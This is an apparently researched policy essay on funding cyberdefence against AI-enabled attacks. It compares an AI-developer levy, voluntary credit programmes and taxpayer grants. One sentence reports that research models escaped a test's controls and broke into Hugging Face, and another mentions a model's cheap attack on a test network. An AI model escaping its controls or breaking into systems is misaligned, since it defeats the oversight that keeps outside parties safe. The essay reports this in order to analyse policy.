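On June 25, less than four weeks after Shimel's article, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to coordinate the fixing of flaws in critical open-source software. Its founding backers include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Coordination also costs money, and no single company has much reason to pay for Easterly's atlas, which is a coordination tool. Shimel's objection is most persuasive as advice about the order of spending, with the atlas funded first and the programs to fix chosen afterwards. Congress would probably take long enough to consider a levy that work on the atlas could begin in the meantime.

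### Changing behaviour or raising money

Governments tax things for two quite different reasons, and it matters which one applies here.

A corrective tax is meant to change what people do. The government estimates the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others and charges that amount. If an extra ton of soot from a factory does $50 of damage to the neighbours, the tax is $50 a ton, and the factory will cut its soot wherever it can do so for less than that. The tax has succeeded if the air is cleaner, even if it raises little money.

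To set the rate of a levy, the government first decides how much money it needs, then divides that sum by the size of the base, which is whatever it has chosen to tax. It would like the base to stay as large as possible.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an article for the Tax Policy Center in Washington, Gordon and Patel explain why a single AI tax can't be good at both slowing AI down and raising money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably won't slow AI down much.

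A flat charge on AI use would be a poor corrective tax for cyberattacks, because criminals would pay the same rate as everyone else. To change behaviour, the charge would have to vary with the danger. Suppose two developers each owe $200 million, and the law takes off 25% for safeguards that pass an independent test. Each developer would be willing to spend up to $50 million on passing. But if both pass, the fund receives $300 million instead of $400 million, so the better the incentive works, the less money defenders get. A legislature could raise the basic rate to make up for this. It would also need a test that developers couldn't learn to pass without making their models safer.

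The simplest course is to treat the charge as a way of raising money, and to deal with dangerous models through regulation or liability.

### What to charge for

Several American politicians proposed taxes on AI in 2026, but none intended the money for cyberdefence. Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data centres, for instance, would help the communities and workers most affected by their construction. Many of the others would support workers who lose their jobs to AI. These proposals are useful here only because their sponsors also had to decide what to tax.

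A government could charge the levy in four main ways. It could base the levy on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, or on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and for which developers usually bill. It could also take a percentage of developers' revenue, or add a charge to what businesses pay for AI.

| Base | How easy to measure | How to avoid it | Who probably bears it |
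|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Fairly easy for very large models | Train abroad, or imitate an existing model cheaply | Developers' owners at first |
| **Tokens** | Easy on developers' own servers | Change how the model splits text, or run an open-weight model | Customers, especially of cheap models |
| **Revenue** | Easy once the law says which revenue counts | Bundle AI with other products | Owners and customers, in unknown shares |
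| **Enterprise use** | Easy from invoices | Run an open-weight model, or buy AI inside other software | Business customers, including hospitals |

Training compute looks attractive as a base for the levy because regulators already use it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so large developers have to track it. A charge on training also falls on the developer before there are any customers to pass it to. Once a model is finished, the cost of making it doesn't change the most profitable price, so the owners probably absorb the charge at first. Later they may train fewer models. Gordon and Patel object that a compute tax discourages the work that improves models, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A charge on training also misses the computing used to run finished models, which accounts for 67% of AI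 computing expenditure according to slides by Zemlin (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation.

A token tax would reach that larger share, and developers already count tokens. But tokens aren't a standard unit. Each developer decides how its models split text, and one that switched to longer tokens would owe less tax for the same work. Also, if the tax were fixed in cents per token, it would take a growing share of the price as tokens got cheaper. According to Zemlin's slides, the cost per token fell 280-fold in two years. That is probably a well-known estimate for matching the abilities of one 2022 model, so it exaggerates the fall in what customers pay. Gordon and Patel add that the tax would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike and spread through the economy, since businesses use AI to make other things.

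A levy on revenue adjusts automatically when prices change. A 1% rate would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of revenue it covered. The hard part is deciding which revenue counts. A company that sells only AI models would pay on nearly everything it earned, but Google builds AI into its search engine and email, so somebody would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

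A charge on revenue also does not guarantee that a company's owners pay. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Google responded by adding 2% to bills for advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%.

Charging for enterprise use comes closest to making beneficiaries pay, because banks and retailers use a lot of free software and would benefit from its repair. The charge would exempt students and other private users, including criminals with personal subscriptions, but hospitals would have to pay it in full.

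Gordon and Patel think that a tax on windfall profits would do the least damage to AI use, because it would not reduce the investment that produces those profits. They also say that windfall profits are hard to capture and that any real revenue may be years away. That rules out a windfall tax for a fund that is supposed to finish its work in 2028.

All of these bases miss open-weight models running on a user's own machines. A criminal who downloads one buys no tokens and doesn't appear in any developer's accounts. A levy can cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, as sales taxes do, but it can't be charged to a Chinese developer for giving a model away. This weakens the argument from cause, since Britain's NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs partly to cheap open models. It weakens the argument from ability to pay much less.

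Revenue above a generous allowance seems the best of these bases for raising a known sum. The government could fix the total and split it among developers in proportion to their revenue above the allowance. If three developers had $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion above the allowance, they would pay $600 million, $300 million and $100 million towards a $1 billion fund.

### Five cents per million tokens

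A token tax is still the easiest way to see how small the levy could be. The investor Mark Cuban estimated that 50 cents per million tokens would raise $10 billion a year, which implies about 20 quadrillion taxable tokens. A tax of 5 cents per million on the same number of tokens would raise $1 billion.

The real number may well be larger. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or almost 16 quadrillion a year. That includes a lot of free use inside Google's own products, which a tax on sales would miss. If the law counted that use, the rate could be well under 5 cents.

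A flat tax of 5 cents per million tokens would raise the price of some models far more than others. At late-2025 list prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so the tax would have added 1% and 0.2%. DeepSeek's V3.2 cost about 28 cents and 42 cents, so it would have added 18% and 12%. The largest percentage increases would therefore fall on the cheap models that a poor town is likely to choose, which is another reason to base the levy on revenue.

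The definition of a taxable token also matters. An AI agent working on a long task keeps rereading what it has already done, and Anthropic charged a tenth of its normal reading price for this, which was 50 cents per million tokens on Opus 4.5. A charge of 5 cents per million tokens would add 10% to that price.

Even a 10% levy wouldn't deter criminals. It would add about $17, and probably less, to the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's test network.

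These calculations assume that the fund needs $1 billion every year, but Easterly's $1 billion appears to be the total for a programme ending in 2028. On Cuban's base, a levy of 5 cents would cover that total in one year, or 2.5 cents in two. Keeping the repaired software safe after that would require more money, though presumably less.

### What happened to earlier levies

Governments have often charged an industry for a problem connected with it. Three examples suggest what might go wrong.

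In 1980 the US Congress created Superfund to clean up toxic waste sites, including sites whose polluters had gone bankrupt or disappeared. It taxed crude oil and industrial chemicals, and later added a small tax on large companies' income. A levy on AI developers would follow much the same logic, that the industry that supplied the dangerous material should pay when the culprit can't. By the mid-1990s the Superfund taxes were raising roughly $1.5 billion a year, but Congress let them expire at the end of 1995. The fund's uncommitted money ran out in 2003, and ordinary taxpayers took over most of what the taxes had paid for. Congress brought back the chemical taxes in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023.

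So levies can stop too. This one lasted fifteen years, however, which is thirty times as long as OpenAI's gift is meant to.

A levy's rate may have to rise sharply if an industry's revenue shifts to services the levy doesn't cover, as happened with the Universal Service Fund. Since the late 1990s, American telephone companies have paid a share of their interstate and international revenue into the fund, which spends more than $8 billion a year to support rural phone service, poor households, schools and rural clinics. As customers moved from long-distance calls to internet services outside the levy, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to keep raising the rate. It was under 6% in 2000 and above 35% throughout 2025. Most companies add the charge to their customers' bills.

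The same thing could happen to the three developers above. If the largest reclassified half of its $60 billion as ordinary software revenue, the second developer's bill would rise from $300 million to about $429 million, even though its own revenue hadn't changed. A law that fixed the total would need a broad definition of AI revenue and a cap on the rate. Opponents also challenged the Universal Service Fund in the Supreme Court, arguing that Congress had handed its taxing power to an agency. They lost in 2025, but Congress would be wise to write the purpose and limits of an AI levy into the law.

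Britain's Economic Crime Levy avoids most arguments about measurement by charging each business a fixed sum according to its size. It applies to banks, law firms, casinos and other businesses that have to guard against money laundering, if their UK revenue exceeds £10.2 million. In the first year the charges were £10,000, £36,000 and £250,000. The government wanted to raise about £100 million a year, and doubled the top charge in 2024 to keep the levy near that target.

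Fixed sums are cheap to collect and hard to avoid, but they are crude. A bank with £20 billion of revenue paid the same as one with £2 billion, however careful either was. With only a few AI developers to charge, the increases between bands would be very large, and a company approaching the next band would have good reason to pause its growth.

### Innovation, pass-through and diverted money

If a $1 billion levy shrank the AI industry, which is the usual objection to taxing a new industry, the effect would be hard to detect. Zemlin's slides put the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $700 billion for 2026, and $1 billion is about 0.14% of that. Small developers need protection because they have less money and fewer lawyers, so the law could exempt the first $500 million of every company's revenue. At a 1% rate, a company with $600 million in revenue would then owe $1 million,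 and no company's bill would jump when its revenue passed the threshold.

A related complaint is that charging AI companies sets a precedent for making every technology provider answer for what its customers do. Calderone replies in ReversingLabs that AI companies' obligations should grow with their influence, because so much of the economy is coming to depend on a few of them. A levy also sets a fairly mild precedent, because it requires no finding of fault. Telephone companies, for example, pay for rural service without being accused of any wrongdoing.

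Developers might also pass the levy on to defenders who buy AI. A hospital whose security tools used 10 billion tokens a year would pay $500 more at 5 cents per million tokens, if the developer passed on the full levy. The hospital would gain much more than that if the fund repaired even one program it depends on. At Cuban's 50 cents, the same hospital would pay $5,000, which is a more serious amount.

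Exempting defenders would be a mistake, because looking for flaws to fix is very similar to looking for flaws to exploit, and every customer would claim to be a defender. It is simpler to charge everyone and give money back to hospitals and utilities through grants.

The objection to a levy with the best evidence behind it is that governments may divert the money. American states collect fees on phone bills to pay for emergency call centres, and the FCC reports to Congress every year on which states spent some of the money on something else. It has repeatedly named New York and New Jersey.

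Diversion can also be legal and hard to see. After Congress reinstated the Superfund taxes, it cut the programme's ordinary funding for 2024 by more than half, counting on the tax receipts to make up the difference. The taxes still went to toxic waste, as promised, but much of the benefit went to the general budget. The same could happen to a cyberdefence levy if Congress took $1 billion from AI developers and then trimmed CISA's budget. Gordon and Patel warn of a "fiscal illusion", in which people believe a narrow AI tax has solved a much larger budget problem. Legislators might similarly believe that a levy had dealt with hospital security.

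The law could make the levy lapse in any year when federal spending on the same work falls below its current level. Developers would then have a reason to watch the budget closely, though they might also favor cuts. It may be safer to give the money to an independent body that must publish what it paid for.

The law should also require developers to pay the levy in cash. Calderone complained that Anthropic had committed $100 million in credits for finding flaws and only $4 million for fixing them in open-source software. If developers could pay in credits, they would count the credits at list price, which is more than the computing costs them, and a maintainer who needed money to hire a reviewer would get credits instead.

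## The case for voluntary support from AI companies

By September 2026, AI companies had promised defenders more than $1 billion in voluntary help, mostly as credits for their own models. Supporters of this approach argue that companies can act faster than legislatures, know their own models best, and have good reason to protect their customers and reputations.

### Why companies might do this well

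Defenders may not have long to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) forecasts that within 6 to 12 months many other developers will have models that match Anthropic's best at finding flaws, and might release them without safeguards. A levy that Congress passed in 2028 would come too late to help defenders prepare for those models. OpenAI's president, Brockman, makes the same argument for his company in *The Defender's Window*. He expects AI to favour defenders eventually, but only if they fix their old flaws before attackers find them.

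OpenAI has moved quickly. After the summer's attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and technical help. On September 3 it announced a programme a thousand times as large.

Developers can also give defenders access to models that are not on general sale. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one such model in April 2026, and only Anthropic could let Microsoft or the Linux Foundation search their own code with it before attackers had anything similar. A government with $100 million of levy receipts could have hired a lot of engineers, but it could not have bought that access.

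The claim that developers know their models best is weaker. Developers will usually learn about a new ability before legislators do, but they may discover it by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's research models escaped the controls on a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman concedes that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

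Self-interest is probably a more reliable motive than generosity. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and notes that they support much of its infrastructure. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds its services on open-source software, and accepts that "responsibility cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers". That fits Varian's model, in which the party with the most to gain pays. But a cloud company loses very little when a rural waterworks floods. The argument for supporting organisations like the waterworks has to rest on reputation, and an AI company may worry about its reputation only while the attacks are in the news.

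### What the companies have promised

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. Participants got access to Mythos Preview and shared up to $100 million in credits for use during the trial period. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many widely used programs, received $1.5 million. The other $2.5 million went to two Linux Foundation bodies, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Alpha-Omega, which makes grants for security work on free software.

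In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet its security requirements first. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a wider Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

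Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund in August for organisations that help open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the fund is for patching flaws, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. TNW (2026) said the fund targeted the real bottleneck, since Glasswing had found flaws faster than anyone could patch them. But this fund too consists of credits, which can pay for a model to draft a patch but not for the maintainer who has to check it.

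The largest gift is OpenAI's $1 billion programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. It is for water and power utilities, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Daybreak is OpenAI's restricted service for defenders. Its Blue tier offers the company's main models for everyday defensive work, and its Red tier offers specialised models for riskier jobs such as testing whether an attack works. The $1 billion includes training and technical support, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the sum only as credit for OpenAI's own products.

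The most useful cash gift is a much smaller one, the $12.5 million that AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly gave Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in early 2026 to help maintainers cope with large numbers of AI-written bug reports. AWS gave $2.5 million of it. Alpha-Omega had already spent four years paying for security engineers, audits and better release tools. With Alpha-Omega's 2025 grants, for example, the Python Software Foundation got better at detecting malware in its public library of code, and the developers of Node.js, which runs a large share of web services, fixed two serious flaws.

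The largest sum is the $5 billion that IBM and its software subsidiary Red Hat committed to Project Lightwell, along with more than 20,000 engineers. But Red Hat sells the fixes by subscription, so this is a business investment. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, the engineers would use up the $5 billion in 20 months, so many of them are probably part-time on the project or were already doing similar work. Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026) reports a similar but smaller commitment of $50 million and 100 engineers from the security company Chainguard.

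| Programme | Amount | Form | Recipients | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF pool** | $12.5 million | Cash | Open-source projects | No end date given |
| **Glasswing donations** | $4 million | Cash | Three open-source bodies | One-off |
| **Glasswing credits** | Up to $100 million | Credits | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | The trial period |
| **Defender Advantage Fund** | $35 million | Credits | Groups helping maintainers | Pilot grants first |
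| **Daybreak for Frontline Defenders** | $1 billion | Credits, with some staff time | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers | Six months |
| **Project Lightwell** | $5 billion | Commercial investment and staff time | Subscribers, with fixes offered to the original projects | No end date given |

The cash totals at most $16.5 million. It may be only $14 million, because Anthropic's $2.5 million gift to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF is exactly a fifth of the five-company pool and may already be counted in it. In either case, the AI companies promised roughly $70 to $80 in credits and support for every dollar of cash.

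Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this help defenders have used. By early December 2026, halfway through OpenAI's six months, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a total. OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces on Daybreak, including security companies and police forces, but that count dates from the day it announced the $1 billion. It also mentioned a meeting of utilities that together serve more than half the US population, though Help Net Security points out that this figure measures attendance. OpenAI was still inviting applications for the $1 billion on its *Daybreak* page in October.

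OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that is $1.5 million a month. To get through $1 billion in six months at that price, OpenAI would need about 110 users, each matching NATO's peak use. Some of the money will go to training and support, and NATO's own use may not count towards the billion. But a waterworks with one IT worker will use a tiny fraction of what NATO does, so spending the rest by March would take a great many of them.

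### What a dollar of credits is worth

When a developer announces $100,000 of credits, it is valuing them at its own list price. The credits usually cost the developer less than that to provide, and they may be worth even less to the organisation that receives them.

Suppose a developer gives $100,000 of credits each to a bank, a hospital and a town, and that serving each grant in full costs $30,000 in computing. The bank had already planned to buy $100,000 of use. The hospital's security engineers want to use the model for a full review of its systems. The hospital values that review at $60,000, so it would not have paid list price. The town's one IT worker uses a fifth of the credits before they expire, on work the town values at $5,000.

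| | List price | Cost to the developer | Worth to the recipient | New defensive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |
| **Hospital** | $100,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | A full review |
| **Town** | $100,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | A little |

If an AI developer gives a bank credits with a list price of $100,000, and the bank would have bought them anyway, the developer loses a sale and the bank saves $100,000, but nobody's security improves. The same thing could have happened in Glasswing, because Anthropic offered credits to a group that included some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how much each participant used.

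The hospital is the strongest example in favor of credits. Its credits cost the developer $30,000 and are worth twice that to the hospital, not counting whatever patients gain from a safer hospital. For the town, $6,000 in cash would have done more good than credits and cost the developer the same. A contractor could have used that money to take the pump controllers off the open internet, or at least to start.

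So credits do more than an equally costly cash gift when defenders have staff who can use them, and less when they don't. The $30,000 cost also depends on the developer having spare computing capacity. If capacity is short, the developer has to turn away paying customers to serve the hospital, and the gift costs it close to the full $100,000.

The announced value of donated credits depends on prices the donor sets, so a donor can double that value without supplying any more computing. Mythos Preview's list price per token was five times that of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, so $100 million of Mythos credits bought as many tokens as $20 million of Opus credits would have. The Mythos tokens may well have been worth the higher price, because the model was much better at finding flaws.

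Many of OpenAI's recipients wouldn't have to pay the standard price anyway. Under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), American federal, state, local and tribal governments can buy Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. A town that receives $100,000 of Blue credits, counted at the standard price, therefore saves at most $50,000. The discount also suggests that serving the models costs OpenAI less than half the standard price, though companies sometimes sell at a loss to win customers.

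Recipients put a lot of weight on getting the tools free. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) wrote that "None of this matters if the cost is prohibitive" and argued that maintainers would adopt the tools widely only if access were free. His foundation received money from Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but he is surely right that a volunteer won't pay $125 per million tokens to fix software that earns nothing.

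### What comes with the credits

Credits tie the defender to one supplier. A utility that builds its security checks around Daybreak can't spend its remaining credits on Claude, or use them to pay a person. Access can also end without notice. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by late August, but a hospital using either model for a security review when access ended would have had to stop or find another tool.

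Brockman replies that defenders have "plenty of competitors in the ecosystem to evaluate", and that which tool they pick matters less than starting now. That is true of a company with a budget, but an organisation that can only afford free tools is limited to what donors offer. It can at least make switching easier by keeping its findings, tests and instructions in a form that another company's model can use.

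Expiry is a more serious problem. OpenAI's six months end in early March 2027, and many American towns begin their budget year in July, so a town that wants to continue will have to find money partway through a year it has already budgeted. Offers to individual maintainers have the same limit. Willison (2026), in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*, noted that Anthropic was giving up to 10,000 of them a $200-a-month subscription for six months, worth $12 million at list price if every place is filled. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* offers maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, but software will keep acquiring flaws after these subscriptions end.

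OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a half-price offer to governments that lasts until the end of 2028. A town that used $1,000 of Blue credits a month could continue for $500, but private hospitals and nonprofits don't get that offer. Short programmes are also better suited to one-off work than to ongoing work. A defender can sensibly use six months of credits to clear a backlog of old flaws in its code, but it would be unwise to hand its monitoring to a service it may not be able to afford once the credits run out.

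When support is voluntary, the company chooses who receives it. Anthropic picked most of its June group because an attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. No town waterworks serves that many, but a waterworks' suppliers might qualify, and helping them follows the principle of paying whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. However, helping suppliers doesn't protect a pump controller that the town itself has left exposed.

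The choice also affects competition. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and as launch partners they had access to a model that smaller rivals could not get. CX Today reports growing tension among technology companies over how developers distribute these models.

Anthropic defends its restrictions on safety grounds, arguing that the greatest danger comes from letting someone instruct the model directly and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. On that basis, it began running Mythos 5 in August inside Claude Security, its code-scanning service for business customers. Safety is a good reason to decide carefully who may use the model without safeguards, and a public body handing out access would have to make similar decisions. But it has little bearing on who has to pay. Business customers pay the normal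 rate for these scans, and a hospital could receive them free without any added danger. The Defender Advantage Fund does something like this for open-source software.

Critics also suspect that the offer is marketing. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* expresses this suspicion in its title, but accepts that Brockman may be right about the danger. Free trials are a common way to find customers, and some of the utilities that try Daybreak will presumably buy it later. The help is still useful to them, but those sales would mean that OpenAI is giving up less than $1 billion. OpenAI's commercial interest also favours credits over cash, even where cash would do more good, such as when a utility needs to replace an old pump controller.

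Alpha-Omega's pooled cash avoids most of these problems. The grants don't tie projects to one donor's models, and the donors decide where the money goes together with maintainers and security specialists. Anthropic suggested in April that "an independent, third-party body" might be the best home for this kind of work in the medium term. The companies could move much closer to that without waiting for a law by paying a tenth of their next commitment in cash. A tenth of OpenAI's $1 billion would be $100 million, eight times the whole five-company pool.

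### When subscribers get the fix first

Lightwell raises a different objection, because IBM and Red Hat are selling protection that many poorer organisations also need. Its basic service launched with more than 6,500 repaired software packages. Subscribers can get a fix for the old version they already run, which spares them a risky upgrade. A more exclusive tier, open only to financial firms at launch, lets members report a flaw and request a fix under embargo, so the details stay secret for a time. Lightwell's early adopters include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa.

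During an embargo, a bank may have the fix while a hospital running the same software does not. The hospital is in more danger if news of the flaw leaks, or if an attacker gets the repaired version and finds the flaw by comparing it with the old one.

The companies reply that they always send fixes back to the original project. Red Hat calls this its "upstream-always" model, and says it plans to open the exclusive tier to healthcare and government later. Sending fixes back is valuable, but a volunteer still has to review and accept each one before other users get it. And if the project maintains only its newest version, a hospital running an older one has to upgrade or stay exposed, while the bank pays to avoid that choice.

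Still, subscriptions like Lightwell's are a standard way around free-riding. Banks pay because they get something that others don't, and some of what they pay for then reaches everyone. Without the head start, fewer banks would subscribe and some of the fixes might never exist, so removing it would not necessarily give everyone every fix at once. A government could pay for hospitals and utilities to join, or IBM and Red Hat could let them in free at little cost, since a patch is cheap to copy once written and tested. Short embargoes with a published limit would help everyone else.

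### What the companies ask of governments

The companies don't claim that their voluntary support is enough. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyberdefence. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS, as well as security companies and financial firms such as Capital One and Mastercard (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). OpenAI later counted 156 signatories.

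OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists requests for each group. The signatories want governments to pay for cyberdefence, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act". They also want governments to share threat intelligence, widen access to restricted models, give hospitals and utilities defensive AI with practical support, and impose consequences on attackers. They want every organisation's leaders to treat security as urgent, and security companies to make their tools usable by essential services and help install them.

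For AI companies, the list includes "significant funding", along with access to models, training and hands-on support. The letter contains no amount, deadline or formula for dividing the cost. OpenAI announced its billion a week later, which counts in its favour, but a company could sign the letter and give nothing. A levy would solve this free-riding problem. Governments that followed the letter's advice would also spend some of their money on the signatories' products. The advice could still be right, since hospitals may well need those products, but the signatories' commercial interest is a reason for governments to buy through open competition and consider whether staff or new equipment would help more.

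A month later, the largest American developers had an obvious opportunity to make a firmer promise when leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

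None of this obliges a company to pay for anyone else's defence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Better controls could spare defenders some attacks, particularly if they stop a developer's own agents from breaking into other people's systems. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Even then, the law would govern how developers control their models and would not entitle a waterworks, for example, to money from them.

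## The case for taxpayers

The companies that signed OpenAI's open letter want governments to pay for much of the defence that essential services need, but the case for public money doesn't depend on their support. Nearly everyone benefits when hospitals and water systems keep working, and a government can tax nearly everyone. It can also give these services cash, which they can spend on pump controllers and staff as well as AI. The United States has already funded cyber defence this way, through a $1 billion grant programme for states and towns. The last of its four annual instalments was for 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had not replaced the programme.

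### Why this might be a public job

National defence is economists' usual example of a public good. An army that deters an invasion protects every resident, including those who don't pay for it, so governments fund armies through taxes. Some cyberdefence is similar. Colin Ahern, New York State's director of security and intelligence, testified at a House hearing in May alongside Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer. Ahern argued that nobody would expect a local portmaster to fight off a foreign warship, yet towns face foreign governments' hackers largely alone.

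The comparison to national defense works well for attackers who serve a foreign state. Ransom gangs are more like burglars, since taxpayers fund the police who pursue burglars but expect homeowners to buy their own locks.

Public funding for cyber defence makes sense when the defence also protects people outside the organisation buying it. Suppose securing a county's emergency-call system costs $100,000. It would prevent $60,000 of expected losses to the county's residents and $80,000 to people in neighbouring counties whose calls pass through the same system. The total benefit is $140,000, but the county won't pay $100,000 to save its residents $60,000. If the state or federal government covers slightly more than 40% of the cost, the county's share drops below $60,000 and it goes ahead.

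By this reasoning, the public share of the cost should depend on how much of the benefit reaches outsiders. A government could reasonably pay nearly all the cost of a fix to free software, because almost all the benefit goes to outsiders. Protecting the computers that run a town's payroll does very little for anyone outside the town, so the main argument for helping is that the town is poor.

Another reason for taxpayers to pay is that they can afford it. The grant programme averaged $250 million a year, or about 75 cents per American, while the federal government spends around $7 trillion a year.

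### Operation Patchlight and two other proposals

The most detailed spending plan is *Operation Patchlight* (2025), written by Miles Brundage, a former senior policy researcher at OpenAI, for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He argues that one gang can make millions from a single flaw in open-source software, while the gains from fixing it are spread thinly among the software's users. The plan would spend $2.4 billion over three years and obtain further help from AI companies.

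| Part of the plan | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-source code, rest of 2025** | $100 million | Finding and fixing flaws with AI, and paying people to check the results |
| **Open-source code, 2026** | $300 million | The same |
| **Open-source code, 2027** | $1 billion | The same |
| **Tools for defenders** | $1 billion | Fast grants to companies and nonprofits that build AI tools for critical infrastructure |
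| **Access to AI, from the companies** | $1 billion a year for five years | Free or cheap model use inside software that critical infrastructure defenders use |

The tools are for people like a hospital's only systems administrator. An AI assistant would suggest how to install a new patch without breaking other software, make the changes and write the documentation. IFP reports that American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Companies that sell security tools have mostly ignored such customers, who are scattered and have little money. The $1 billion in grants is meant to create enough demand for private investors to follow.

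Brundage expects the plan to pay for itself if it reduces the problem even slightly. He puts the cost of cyber incidents in American health care at more than $15 billion in 2023. If losses stayed at that level for three years, preventing about 5% of them would cover the plan's $2.4 billion cost, not counting any benefit to power companies or banks, but nobody knows whether the plan would prevent that much.

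The companies have since offered much of what Brundage wanted from them. OpenAI's programme for front-line defenders provides $1 billion over six months, as large a contribution as he sought from the whole industry in a year. The federal government does not seem to have spent anything on the scale of the $2.4 billion he proposed, so the plan still lacks the cash to pay people to check and install fixes. Brundage allows some of this cash to come from philanthropy and industry, so a levy on AI developers could fund part of the plan.

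In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro make a smaller proposal, a one-time, $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems. The government would pay only if someone else contributed too. Kertai and Castro work at the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. They made the proposal in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

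Kertai and Castro don't set the ratio or say who would have to provide the match, and both matter. If the match came from the organisations being helped, a poor town could not take part. If AI companies matched $500 million of public money with $500 million in credits, the programme would look like $1 billion of work. But if each dollar of credit cost the companies 30 cents to provide, they would have spent only $150 million.

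CSIS's broader strategy, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, recommends that Congress fund open-source developers, small and medium-sized businesses and the owners of critical infrastructure, including local utilities. The executive branch would decide which flaws to fix first and share guidance. CSIS also proposes a national system for tracking breaches, which CISA would design and a new federally funded research centre would run. The tracking system may be the most useful of these ideas, because the United States has already spent a lot on local cyberdefence without learning much about what that spending prevented.

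### A billion dollars for states and towns

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in the infrastructure law of November 2021. The law provided $200 million for fiscal 2022, $400 million for 2023, $300 million for 2024 and $100 million for 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handled the money, and CISA reviewed the plans and projects.

Each state had to set up a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan covering 16 required elements. It then had to pass at least 80% of its grant to local governments, with part of that reserved for rural areas. Recipients also had to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a free self-assessment, every year.

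Under the matching rules, states and towns had to cover 10% of a project's cost in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and 40% in the fourth. A rising share makes sense if the federal government wants to start projects that towns will later take over, but less sense if it is paying for benefits to outsiders, which don't shrink over time.

The fullest official account of what happened next is *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It reports that by August 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which contains FEMA and CISA, had provided about $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories. That was less than 30% of the $600 million meant for the programme's first two years.

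| Type of project | Number | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Several types combined** | 333 | $75 million |
| **New equipment** | 187 | $22 million |
| **Monitoring** | 43 | $22 million |
| **Risk assessment** | 94 | $20 million |
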